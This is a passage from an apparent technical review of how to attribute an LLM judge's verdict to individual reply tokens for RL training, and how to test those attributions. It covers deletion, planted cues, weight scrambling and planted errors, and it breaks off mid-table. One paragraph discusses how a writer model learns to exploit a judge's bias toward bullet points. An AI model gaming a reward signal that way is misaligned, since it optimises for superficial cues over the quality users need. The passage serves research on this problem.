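Logarithms and limits reduce the effect of extreme scores without a list. Suppose a full stop in a reply of 200 tokens scores 10 and every other token scores 0.1. Grad2Reward's softmax, at a temperature of 1, would give the full stop 99% of the reward. GRAIL's scaling would give it the maximum weight of 5 and every other token about 0.96, so the full stop would get 2.5% of the total. This is much better if the full stop's high score is an artefact. But if the high-scoring token is "three" in "three days" and the verdict depends on it, the same scaling shrinks a correct score just as much.

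Another option is to add up the scores in each sentence. Walker and Ewetz also work with whole sentences, but mainly to save computation. Adding up the scores makes the heat map easier to read, and small errors within a sentence may cancel, but it hides which words the score came from. In the original fever reply, a high score on the last full stop would count towards the sentence about the doctor, so an artefact would make the attribution look right.

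A sentence's summed score also depends on its length. The fever reply's three sentences have 12, 14 and 13 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. When the judge is very confident, Grad2Reward gives each token a nearly equal share, so the sentences get about 31%, 36% and 33% of the reward. The paracetamol sentence gets the most only because it is the longest. Averaging over tokens would remove this effect, but then one decisive word would count for less in a long sentence than in a short one.

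None of these remedies shows whether a sentence scores high because of its content or its position, but moving the sentence can. If the advice about the doctor keeps its high score when moved to the middle of the reply, the score is probably due to the content. If whatever sentence now comes last gets the high score instead, the score is probably due to the position. A program could also subtract the average score for each position over many replies. That would remove the U, but it would also penalise replies that put important advice first or last for good reason.

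### Training on superficial scores

The effect of misplaced credit depends partly on how likely the writer was to choose the token that receives it. In basic policy-gradient training, the update to a token's logit is proportional to its credit multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the writer gave to the token. This factor is 0.01 for a full stop with a probability of 0.99, and 0.7 for a bullet point with a probability of 0.3. The same misplaced credit therefore changes the bullet point's logit 70 times as much as the full stop's.

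It also matters where the misplaced reward falls, since each token's credit in Grad2Reward includes the rewards of all later tokens. Suppose "See a doctor." earns a total reward of 1, of which one token gets 0.7 and each of the others 0.1:

| Token with 0.7 of the reward | Credit of "See" | "a" | "doctor" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The full stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

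If the average credit in the group is 0.5, a misplaced peak at the end does little harm because every token is still above average, almost as if the reply had received a single reward. A misplaced peak at the start is worse because "doctor" is then below average, so training discourages it even though the reply was right.

A biased judge causes a different problem. If bullets make True verdicts more likely, replies with bullets get more total reward, so even ordinary GRPO would teach the writer to use them. Accurate word scores would put the credit on the bullets and could speed this up. A skip list wouldn't prevent it, because it would only move credit to other words within a reply, and replies with bullets would still get more reward. Removing the formatting before the judge reads the reply would take away the incentive, but the judge could then no longer assess any criterion about formatting.

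## Testing the scores by removing and replacing text

Replacing one full stop and running the judge again checks a single score. To check a whole attribution, researchers usually remove the text with the highest scores and measure how much the judge's output changes. If the attribution correctly identifies the text that influenced the judge, the output should change much more than when the same amount of text is removed at random.

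### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the judge gives to True for a reply *x*, and let *T* be the part of the reply with the highest scores, such as the top sentence or the top 20% of tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use two standard measures, which for a judge become

- comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *T*), and
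- sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*T* alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the text a verdict depends on should change the verdict. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because keeping only that text should nearly preserve the verdict.

A hypothetical judge scores the original fever reply, starting from a margin of −4. The sentence about the doctor adds 7, and the sentences about infection and paracetamol add 0.5 each. The full reply then has a margin of 4 and a probability of 0.98.

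| Sentence ranked first | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Infection or paracetamol | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

A random ranking does fairly well here only because it has a one-in-three chance of picking the right sentence. It would do worse at picking out a few words from the whole reply, so neither measure means much unless it is compared with the random result.

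A large effect can also barely change the probability. If other evidence raised the full margin to 10, removing the sentence about the doctor would lower it to 3, and the probability would fall only from 1.00 to 0.95. Comprehensiveness would be 0.05, although the sentence would still add 7 to the margin, as before. Measuring the fall in the margin avoids this problem.

The two measures can also distinguish repeated advice from divided advice, which have the same Shapley values. Both measures are 0 when the reply gives the advice twice, because removing one copy changes nothing and one copy alone is enough. When the advice needs both sentences, both measures are 0.96. But a correct attribution of the repeated advice gets a comprehensiveness of 0 until the test removes both copies, so it's worth removing several amounts of text.

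### Texts with holes in them

The main objection to these tests is that a text with words removed is unlike anything in the judge's training data. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) review the argument that a model's response to a corrupted text may have little to do with how it processed the original. Suppose a judge answers False to anything garbled. An attribution that highlighted "the", "than" and "a" would then get a high comprehensiveness score, because removing those words garbles the reply. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because the few words kept, such as "three days doctor", hardly form a reply.

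Retraining the judge on texts with missing words avoids this problem, because such texts are no longer unfamiliar, but it produces a different judge. After training on replies that lack the word "doctor", the new judge might rely on "appointment" instead, and "doctor" would look unimportant even if the original judge had depended on it. Retraining is therefore a better test of how much information the remaining words carry than of which words affected the verdict of a frozen judge, such as the one in Grad2Reward.

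Replacing the removed tokens with padding tokens takes less computation. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of filler matters, using 1,000 passages from each of two collections: LAMBADA, which contains stories whose last word is hard to predict without the whole passage, and a set of German texts with English translations. For each passage, they removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct last word fell. The six models had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

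The main experiment removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. On a summary of the three falls, input × gradient scored 3.3 to 6.5 times as high as random removal in all 12 combinations of model and collection. This version of input × gradient takes the length of the entry-by-entry product, as GRAIL does, so its scores have no sign. The result is good evidence that a gradient can carry information about large changes, but the test favors input × gradient, which estimates the effect of setting embeddings to zero.

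The padding rerun gave a less encouraging result for one model, Gemma-3 1B. The table shows its scores on LAMBADA, where a higher number means a larger fall:

| Method | Zeros | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Input × gradient | 1.56 | 0.80 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.67 | 0.80 |

With zeros as the filler, input × gradient scored more than twice as high as integrated gradients, but with padding the two were level and only modestly better than random removal. For the LLaMA and Qwen models, the methods ranked in much the same order with either filler. A test of a judge should use at least two fillers, because nobody can tell in advance whether the choice of filler will change the ranking.

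Fisher Scope, one of the paper's new methods, ranks tokens by their influence on all the model's next-word probabilities instead of on one word's. In 10 of the 12 combinations with zeros, either it or a similar method significantly beat the best older method, usually by a small amount. This advantage probably doesn't carry over to a judge, because if True and False hold nearly all the probability, Fisher Scope ranks tokens by the length of the gradient of the verdict margin, which is an ordinary gradient score.

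### Replacing words with likely alternatives

A more natural test fills the gap with words that fit the context. Shilpika and colleagues average over every token that could stand there. Applied to a judge, their score for the token at position *t* would be

*A<sub>t</sub>* = log *p*(*x*) − log Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *B*(*w*) *p*(*x* with *w* at position *t*),

where *B*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* given the words on both sides. A language model predicts only from the words before a position, so the program uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of *w* after the earlier words by the probability of the later words given *w*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

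Suppose the gap in "see a ___" has these possible fillings:

| Word | Probability in this context | Judge's probability of True |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| pharmacist | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average probability of True is 0.82, so the score of "doctor" is log(0.98/0.82), or about 0.17. If a padding token in the same place lowered the probability of True to 0.05, the score would be 2.98. The natural replacement gives a much lower score because the average includes "doctor" itself. If the context made "doctor" 99% likely, the score would fall to about 0.01, even though replacing it with "nurse" would change the probability of True as much as before. The score therefore measures both how much the judge depends on a word and how easily the rest of the text predicts it.

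The replacements aren't always natural to a human reader either. In a prompt that began with "Passage", a small Llama model rated as likely a replacement that would have turned the word into "Passentence".

Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with five others, including input × gradient, on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related measures. They report that it was better than the others or close to them in most cases. The comparison covered only seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is too little to rank the methods. Their method also takes a lot of compute because it runs over the whole vocabulary for every position in the text, so they suggest limiting it to the most likely tokens.

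### Keeping the same amount of text

Another response to the objection is to soften the removal. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed measures that use the scores themselves as probabilities, so every score must lie between 0 and 1. To measure sufficiency, the program keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each embedding with that probability instead. Let *D* be the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after such a change, and *D*<sub>0</sub> the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

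- soft sufficiency = max(0, *D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>keep</sub>) / *D*<sub>0</sub>, and
- soft comprehensiveness = *D*<sub>remove</sub> / *D*<sub>0</sub>.

Higher values are better for both measures. Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this design. A method with larger scores keeps more text, and a model given more of the text usually produces an output closer to the original. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while input × gradient kept 19 and got 0.086.

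Their correction raises every score to the same power *α*, chosen so that the average score equals a target *π*:

(1/*n*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup>* = *π*,

where *n* is the number of tokens. For example, suppose a method gives "See a doctor." these scores:

| | See | a | doctor | . | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Corrected scores, *π* = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

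If the verdict depends only on "doctor", the original scores preserve the verdict 30% of the time. Random scores, which average 0.5, preserve it 50% of the time, so they appear better. With *α* at about 0.24, the method keeps as much text as the random scores do and preserves the verdict 75% of the time. The ranking of the words by score hasn't changed, so the original comparison penalised the method only for having small scores.

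Huang and Chan repeated the corrected test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarised each set of results by the area under its curve. The table gives averages over five tasks:

| Model | Sufficiency, input × gradient | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, input × gradient | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.427 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.467 | 0.365 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
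| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.595 | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.377 |

Input × gradient clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness it was slightly worse than random for two of the three models. Integrated gradients did no better overall. The difference between the two measures may be partly because a film review often expresses its opinion several times. Keeping only a few well-chosen words can therefore preserve the model's answer, but removing those words leaves plenty of other evidence for it.

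The task closest to judging was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". Input × gradient beat random scores on both measures for the two smaller models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it did better than random scores on sufficiency (0.52 against 0.43) but worse on comprehensiveness (0.46 against 0.50). These results are not evidence that gradient scores become more faithful as models grow.

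Grad-ELLM, a method Huang and Chan developed that combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. They chose its number of layers separately for each model and task, using the same measures, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

They also point out that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. It isn't clear whether the models needed that much context or the methods ranked the top words in the wrong order. The correction doesn't remove the original objection, because the test still sets embeddings to zero.

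Huang and Chan also run the model on the altered text with the attention weights from the original, which may help identify attention sinks. In the earlier example, an attention head gave most of its attention to a full stop and the rest to "doctor". Removing the full stop normally raises the head's output from 0.1 to 1, because all the attention moves to "doctor". With the original weights, the output stays at 0.1. If removing a token has a large effect only when attention can move, the token probably mattered as a sink and not for its content.

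### Editing the text or letting the writer continue

All these tests edit a finished text and run the model again. In training, however, a writer that chooses a different word will usually continue differently too. The two kinds of change can give opposite results for the last sentence of the fever reply:

| Change | Rest of the reply stays fixed | Writer continues from the change |
|---|---|---|
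| "If" becomes "Stay" | "Stay the fever lasts more than three days, see a doctor." The verdict is probably still True. | "Stay at home until you feel better." The verdict is False. |
| "doctor" becomes "nurse" | "If the fever lasts more than three days, see a nurse." A strict judge answers False. | "If the fever lasts more than three days, see a nurse or a doctor." The verdict is True. |

Changing a word while keeping the rest of the text fixed shows what the judge depended on, so it is the right test of claim (a). Letting the writer continue from the changed word shows how much that choice affected the final result, which is closer to what training needs. The word "if", for example, is an important choice for the writer even though the judge hardly reacts to it.

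Li and colleagues used both in their work on OAR. OAR-P, the compute-heavy version, replaces tokens in finished solutions with padding tokens. To check its scores, they built what they call an oracle, which takes a correct mathematical solution, replaces one token with the writer's second most likely choice, and lets the writer complete the solution by always choosing the most likely token. If the final answer becomes wrong, the oracle marks the original token as causal.

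Li and colleagues did this for 500 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then counted how many causal tokens were among the top-scoring tokens of each method. OAR-P, which actually replaces tokens, found the most at every cut-off. The gradient version, OAR-G, came next, and both were well ahead of entropy, which measures how uncertain the Qwen model was about each token.

However, the oracle tries only one alternative for each token, the writer's second choice. If that is a synonym, an important token may look unimportant. If the writer gave its first choice nearly all the probability, the second may be a word it would practically never write. Some answers may also have changed because the new continuation always took the most likely token, while the original solution was probably a random sample. Completing the solution in the same way from the unaltered token would control for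 this. The ranking of the three methods might also differ for a judge's verdict, since the outcome here was the writer's own mathematical answer.

### Noise in the continuations

Estimates based on new continuations also vary when nothing has changed. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) estimated a token's effect by sampling several continuations after it and several after the best alternative, then subtracting one rate of correct answers from the other. The experiment tested three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and included only tokens where the writer's top two choices were close.

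Each estimate came from three runs with the same random seeds. Two runs resumed from the internal state the model had stored while writing. The third gave the model the text so far as a new prompt, as published methods usually do. The two runs from the stored state disagreed about whether a token's effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the cases where at least one of the three runs found an effect. Starting from the text instead added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

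The runs differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how the software groups its calculations. A tiny difference in a logit occasionally changes one word, and the text after that word then differs too. When Matteson used software that fixes the order, all three runs were identical, though this check covered only ten problems.

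Most of the disagreements were small. In the main experiment, with four continuations per choice, starting from the text changed 33.8% of the estimates, but only 3.9% switched between positive and negative. The rest moved to or from zero. The changes averaged about zero, so conclusions based on many tokens are probably safe. Lists of important tokens are less reliable. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the lists from the two identical runs shared 84% of their combined tokens, compared with 68% when one run started from the text. For one model, the overlap fell from 63% to 34%.

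Matteson develops software for saving a model's internal state and discloses this interest because the paper recommends resuming from such a state. But the paper's first recommendation is the arithmetic fix, which other people developed.

OAR's oracle uses a single continuation for each token, so some of its labels are probably noise. But noise should mostly hide differences between methods, so it is unlikely to have produced the ranking Li and colleagues found.

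This problem affects a judge much less if it returns only a verdict. The program reads the judge's probabilities directly, without sampling any text, so rounding matters mainly when the margin is close to zero. A judge that writes its reasoning first is fully affected, because a small change early in the explanation can lead to a different verdict.

### Changing the outcome instead of the text

A test can also keep the text fixed and change the prompt. He, Wu and Wang (2026) did this with 400 mathematical solutions in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They told the model either that a solution was correct, with lavish praise, or that it was wrong, with condemnation, and measured how each statement changed the probability of every token in the solution. If these changes identified what made a solution right or wrong, the two statements should often have moved a token's probability in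 opposite directions.

Between 82% and 85% of tokens hardly changed under either statement. Among the 8% to 10% that changed noticeably under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The largest changes were often on full stops and on words such as "But", "So" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical symbols tended to stay the same. Raw counts exaggerate this contrast, since full stops were also among the most common tokens that barely changed. He et al. attribute these unchanged full stops to decimal points.

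They conclude that the size of a change shows how sensitive a token is to the prompt, not how much it contributed to the answer. The change may be tiny even for a digit that decides the answer, because the preceding calculation makes that digit nearly certain. So even an experiment that changes the model's input can rank superficial tokens too highly if it measures the wrong output.

### Removing text in groups

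Removing text can also be a way to compute the scores. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to rate a text with various parts blanked out, then estimates each part's Shapley value from the ratings. That value is the reward given when the writer finishes the part.

In one example, a model continued a film review with "they ultimately contributed to a deeply powerful and moving story." "Moving" scored +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while words in an earlier phrase about disturbing scenes had negative scores. The final full stop scored +0.8, slightly more than "story", so removing text doesn't guarantee that superficial tokens score zero. The full stop's score may still be accurate, because the reward model might score finished sentences higher.

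The cost of exact Shapley values doubles with every added part, so the 39 tokens of the fever reply would take about 550 billion ratings. Cao and colleagues reduce this in two ways:

- The parts can be larger than tokens. Short texts use single tokens, medium ones use grammatical phrases, and long ones use sentences.
- An approximation called the Owen value arranges the parts in nested groups. It tries different selections within a part's own group but keeps or removes each other group as a whole. The number of ratings then grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, which for 39 tokens is on the order of 1,500.

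Removing tokens one at a time took a lot of computation. In a summarisation task, training with token-level scores gained less reward per hour of computing than training with attention-based scores. Phrase-level scores gained more per hour than either, although this comparison used only one training run per method. Removing larger parts of the text takes less computation but can't show which word within a phrase mattered.

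Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reward model can meaningfully rate partial texts. They write that the program would ideally keep some parts fixed, let the writer fill in the rest many times, and average the ratings, but they use blanks because that is more practical. Their method therefore has the same problem with unnatural texts as the deletion tests, and a deletion test that also used blanks couldn't reveal this problem.

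### What a successful test establishes

An attribution passes all the tests on a judge if removing its top words lowers the margin far more than removing random words, different fillers give the same result, and replacing the top words with likely alternatives also lowers the margin. Passing is strong evidence for claim (a), at least for the replies and changes tested.

Passing this test isn't evidence that the words made the reply good, because an attribution could pass just as well on the weak judge that accepts any mention of a doctor. In the original reply, removing the sentence about paracetamol lowers the probability of a pass verdict by only 0.01 because this criterion doesn't cover paracetamol, but someone with a fever may badly need that advice. To measure the loss, physicians or patients would have to compare the replies with and without the sentence.

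## Testing the scores with planted cues and planted errors

A deletion test measures what happens when text is removed, but nobody knows beforehand which words should score highest. Researchers can solve this by planting a cue, which means making a model's answer depend on a word they have chosen. They then check whether each attribution method gives that word a high score.

### Planted cues

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol for this. For film reviews, the simplest version works as follows.

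1. They invented two tokens, #0 and #1, that occurred nowhere in the data.
2. They copied some reviews and inserted one of the tokens at a random place. A copy with #0 counted as negative and a copy with #1 as positive, whatever the review said. The copies made the training data 20% larger.
3. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. They tested both on reviews that all contained a cue. The first model got at least 99.7% right and the second 50%, which is chance. So the first model relied on the cue, and nothing else in the reviews could have given it the answer.
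5. They computed attributions for the first model and counted how often the cue had the highest score.

Two harder cues each involved a pair of tokens. In one, #0 or #1 counted only if a third invented token was also present. In the other, both #0 and #1 were present, and whichever came first decided the label. For both cues, the measure is the share of the pair that ranked in the top two.

The models were BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older kind of network. The table gives the range across three collections of text (short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments). LIME, the last method, hides random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in output.

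| Method | Model | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | LSTM | 100% | 35–76% | 81–92% |
| Gradient × embedding | BERT | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |
| Euclidean length of the gradient | LSTM | 37–100% | 50–54% | 51–56% |
| Euclidean length of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | LSTM | 99–100% | 67–95% | 80–95% |
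| Integrated gradients from zeros | BERT | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |
| LIME | LSTM | 100% | 66–85% | 66–85% |
| LIME | BERT | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% |

Gradient × embedding, the formula in Grad2Reward, was perfect on the LSTM's single-token cues but missed most of BERT's. The gradient's length alone, a seemingly cruder measure, was nearly perfect on BERT. A good result on one model or cue therefore doesn't show that a method will work on another.

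Gradient × embedding and integrated gradients have identical figures on BERT in all nine tests, which is odd because the second method averages at least 100 gradients. The reason may be that BERT first rescales each token's embedding to a standard size. If a program computes the scores just before that step, shrinking an embedding changes nothing until it reaches zero. Both scores are then close to zero for every token, so both methods rank the tokens by the same tiny remainders. Llama and Qwen models also carry the unscaled embedding forward, so they wouldn't have this problem in the same form.

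The results also depended on the reference point. Integrated gradients found 69% to 99% of the single-token cues when BERT's mask token replaced the zeros, and 28% to 79% when a padding token did. All these figures come from one training run per model.

### Repeats on decoder models

Judges are usually decoder models, which write text by predicting the next token, unlike BERT and the LSTM classifier. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran the experiment on GPT-2, a small decoder from 2019, using actors' names as cues. The model had to answer A for a negative review or B for a positive one. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%.

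They then scored each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random one. The random name is a useful control because a name might score high just for being a name. Integrated gradients separated planted names from random ones less well than both LIME and a new method based on attention heads. They didn't test gradient × embedding.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that are closer to the judges in Grad2Reward, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Instead of a cue word, Ye and colleagues planted a decisive example. In one task, the prompt contained sentences labelled True or False, such as "like" with a city (True) and "love" with an animal (False), so the label could depend on either the verb or the object. A single example, "like" with an animal, showed which one mattered, and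 Ye and colleagues tested whether attribution would pick out that example from the ten in the prompt.

The length of the gradient tended to do better than gradient × embedding, and integrated gradients did worst of the three on all six tasks. The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. No method did well on the three tasks with True or False answers. These results are some evidence against gradient × embedding, though the prompts were artificial and the methods scored whole examples rather than words.

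Ye and colleagues found that zeros worked better than padding tokens as the reference for integrated gradients, though they compared the two on only one model. Wu and colleagues found the reverse when they trained with P2T, so neither choice can be assumed to work better.

The most instructive failure was in the answer key, which marked an example as decisive even when the model didn't need it. Masking each example in turn should have found the decisive one almost every time, but on the task with "like" and "love" it ranked that example first in only 50% of cases for Gemma-2-2B. Without the decisive example, the model defaulted to following the verb, and it was still right every time the verb rule was correct. In those cases, an attribution that ignored the planted example was arguably correct. Testing attributions against planted causes therefore requires checking, case by case, that removing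 the planted cause changes the output.

One recent result supports attributing the margin. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trained models on invented facts, then traced their answers back to the training documents containing those facts. Gradients of the log-odds made the critical tokens stand out, while gradients of the usual training loss had not. Counting only the top-scoring tokens, instead of averaging over each document, then raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. For a judge, the log-odds of True are essentially the verdict margin. But this evidence is only suggestive, because a training document influences a model by changing its weights, which a word in the prompt does not do.

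### Scrambling the weights

Planting a cue requires training the model, so the model tested is never the judge that someone uses in practice. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a check that needs no training. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the attribution again. If the highlight hardly changes, it can't reflect anything the model learned.

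They illustrate the test with the function *f* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, whose gradient is (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>). With weights of 3 and −1, the first input matters more, but if scrambling changes the weights to 1 and 2, the second does. A method that highlighted the first input both times would fail the test. For real networks, they scrambled all the weights at once, progressively through the network, or one layer at a time. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods for images, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights.

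The check has known weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due as much to the images as to the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the program draws the random weights. The check is also easy to pass, because any formula that reacts to the weights will give different scores after scrambling, even one that turns the weights into noise.

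For a judge, the check would still be worth running. The untrained model that Chowdhury tested already favoured the edges of a text, so a scrambled judge's scores for the fever reply might resemble the real judge's scores at both ends. That shared part comes from the architecture and can't reflect anything the judge learned about medical advice. (The program should scramble the embeddings as well, since gradient × embedding would otherwise keep one of its two factors.)

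### Planting an error in the reply

The test that fits a judge best leaves the judge alone and plants an error in the text:

1. Take a reply that the judge passes, and change one fact so that the reply no longer meets the criterion.
2. Keep the pair only if the verdict changes from True to False.
3. Attribute the margin of the altered reply, and rank its tokens by how strongly they oppose True.
4. Check whether the error is among the top 10% of tokens.
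5. Compare the result with a random ranking and with a harmless edit of the same length.

The second step matters because a faithful attribution shouldn't highlight an error that the judge missed. The third step uses the margin because Grad2Reward computes no gradient for a False verdict.

Take the fever reply, which has 39 tokens, and change "three days" to "three weeks". With invented figures, the result might be:

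| Reply | Margin | Verdict | Rank of the changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | True | – |
| "three weeks" for "three days" | −3 | False | 2nd |
| "visit a doctor" for "see a doctor" | 3.9 | True | 25th |

"Weeks" is among the top four tokens, so this counts as a hit. A random ranking would put it there 10% of the time. If the error were two tokens long, a random ranking would include at least one of them 20% of the time, so the comparison must use errors of the same length. The harmless edit, "visit", is in the same sentence but did not rank near the top, which is some evidence that the method isn't only reacting to that part of the reply. One hit could be luck, so a real test would need a few hundred pairs.

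A miss is harder to interpret. Suppose a padding token follows "three" instead. The reply then names no time period, so it also fails the criterion, and the judge's margin is −2. Changing "days" to "weeks" lowers the margin by 7, but changing the padding token to "weeks" lowers it by only 1. An attribution that perfectly measured the drop from the padding token could rank "weeks" well down the list and fail the test.

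Using the correct word as the reference would solve this. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does something similar for connections inside a judge, multiplying a gradient by the difference between the values for an original and an altered prompt. Applied to the words of the reply, the score would be

(*e*<sub>weeks</sub> − *e*<sub>days</sub>) · ∂*m*/∂*e*,

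which estimates the change of −7. A tester knows the correct word, but a training program usually doesn't. So a method that misses planted errors because of its null token may be faithful in its own terms and still put too little blame on the word that needs correcting.

### The closest published evidence

No one appears to have published a test of this kind yet for gradient scores from a judge's verdict. Wu and colleagues, for instance, didn't check whether P2T's scores identified a known error.

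*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) is the most similar study. GPT-4o inserted one error into each of many news summaries, such as a wrong name, number or tense, and Vasava and Jiang recorded which tokens had changed. Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters then rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Vasava and Jiang kept a pair of original and altered summaries only if the average rating implied by the judge's probabilities differed between them by at least 0.05. About 50% to 70% of the factual errors and 25% to 40% of the language errors passed this filter. A difference of 0.05 is very small, so far fewer errors would probably flip a True or False verdict. A planted-error test would have to start with many more pairs than it needs, and its results would apply only to errors that change the judge's verdict.

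They traced the errors with activation patching rather than gradients. This method runs the judge on the flawed summary, replaces some of its internal values with those from the correct summary, and measures how much of the original rating returns. In the earliest layers, the effect was concentrated at the altered token for every type of error. In the attention layers, the effect of wrong names and numbers stayed concentrated at that token, while the effect of a wrong preposition also appeared at the next two or three tokens. If gradient scores spread in the same way, a test that counts only the exact token would be too strict for grammatical errors.

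Mittal and Arike also planted errors, in mathematical solutions, but asked the judges to find them. The judges often named the wrong step. When a judge reported an error, the step it named was within two steps of the right one 76% to 81% of the time, and on average 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. The task was easier when the judge was given one step and everything before it. It then rejected 83% to 95% of the bad steps, but also 10% to 30% of the original ones.

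These solutions would make a convenient test for attribution, because we know where each error is and can check whether attribution finds it more accurately than the judges' own answers do. Larger judges may be harder to beat. When Ye and colleagues also asked their models to name the decisive example, the larger models answered better, while the gradient methods tended to do worse on them.

Planted omissions are harder for both approaches. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) added or deleted emotional wording in pairs of otherwise matching texts, then attributed a model's output to features, which are patterns in its internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.79 at locating additions and 0.52 at locating deletions. The attribution methods often agreed with one another but agreed poorly with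 measured effects, so agreement between two methods cannot replace a planted test. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4. A reference model that could see the missing steps rated it 2.2.

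## Comparing the scores with errors that people marked

Planted errors have known positions, but they include only the kinds of mistake that the tester chose. Real texts contain other kinds, which someone has to find first. Researchers in machine translation have paid people to do this for years, and they have also run an experiment close to the one needed for a judge's verdict. They take a model that gives a translated sentence one quality score, attribute that score to the words, and compare the words with the highest attribution scores to those that people marked as wrong.

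### Two measures of agreement

Suppose the German sentence "Der Arzt kam nach drei Tagen" ("The doctor came after three days") comes out in English as "The nurse came after three weeks". An attribution estimates how much each word lowered the quality score:

| | The | nurse | came | after | three | weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Marked as wrong | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

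AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct word. Two wrong words and four correct ones make eight pairs. "Weeks" scores higher than all four correct words, and "nurse" scores higher than all of them except "three", so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores give an average AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

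Recall@K is the share of the top *K* words in the ranking that are wrong, where *K* is the number of wrong words in the sentence. Here *K* is two, and only one of the top two words, "weeks" and "three", is wrong, so Recall@K is 0.5. Random scores would average 2/6, or 0.33, and this chance level rises with the number of errors in the sentence.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so an attribution could have a perfect AUC and still give every word nearly the same reward. Grad2Reward gives words nearly equal rewards when the judge is very confident.

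### The shared task of 2021

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared task on this problem, in which several teams worked on the same data and the organisers compared the results. For each of four language pairs, annotators rated 1,000 to 1,410 translations on a slider and highlighted the words that explained any rating below perfect. A word counted as wrong if most of the annotators had highlighted it, and 12% to 21% of the translated words did. If the translation left something out, the annotators highlighted the untranslated words in the original sentence, but a judged reply has no original sentence in which to mark an omission.

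Some systems learned only from ratings of whole sentences, and others also learned from labels on single words. The table gives AUC and Recall@K for the translated words:

| System | Word labels in training | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT Kyoto | Artificial | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.57 |
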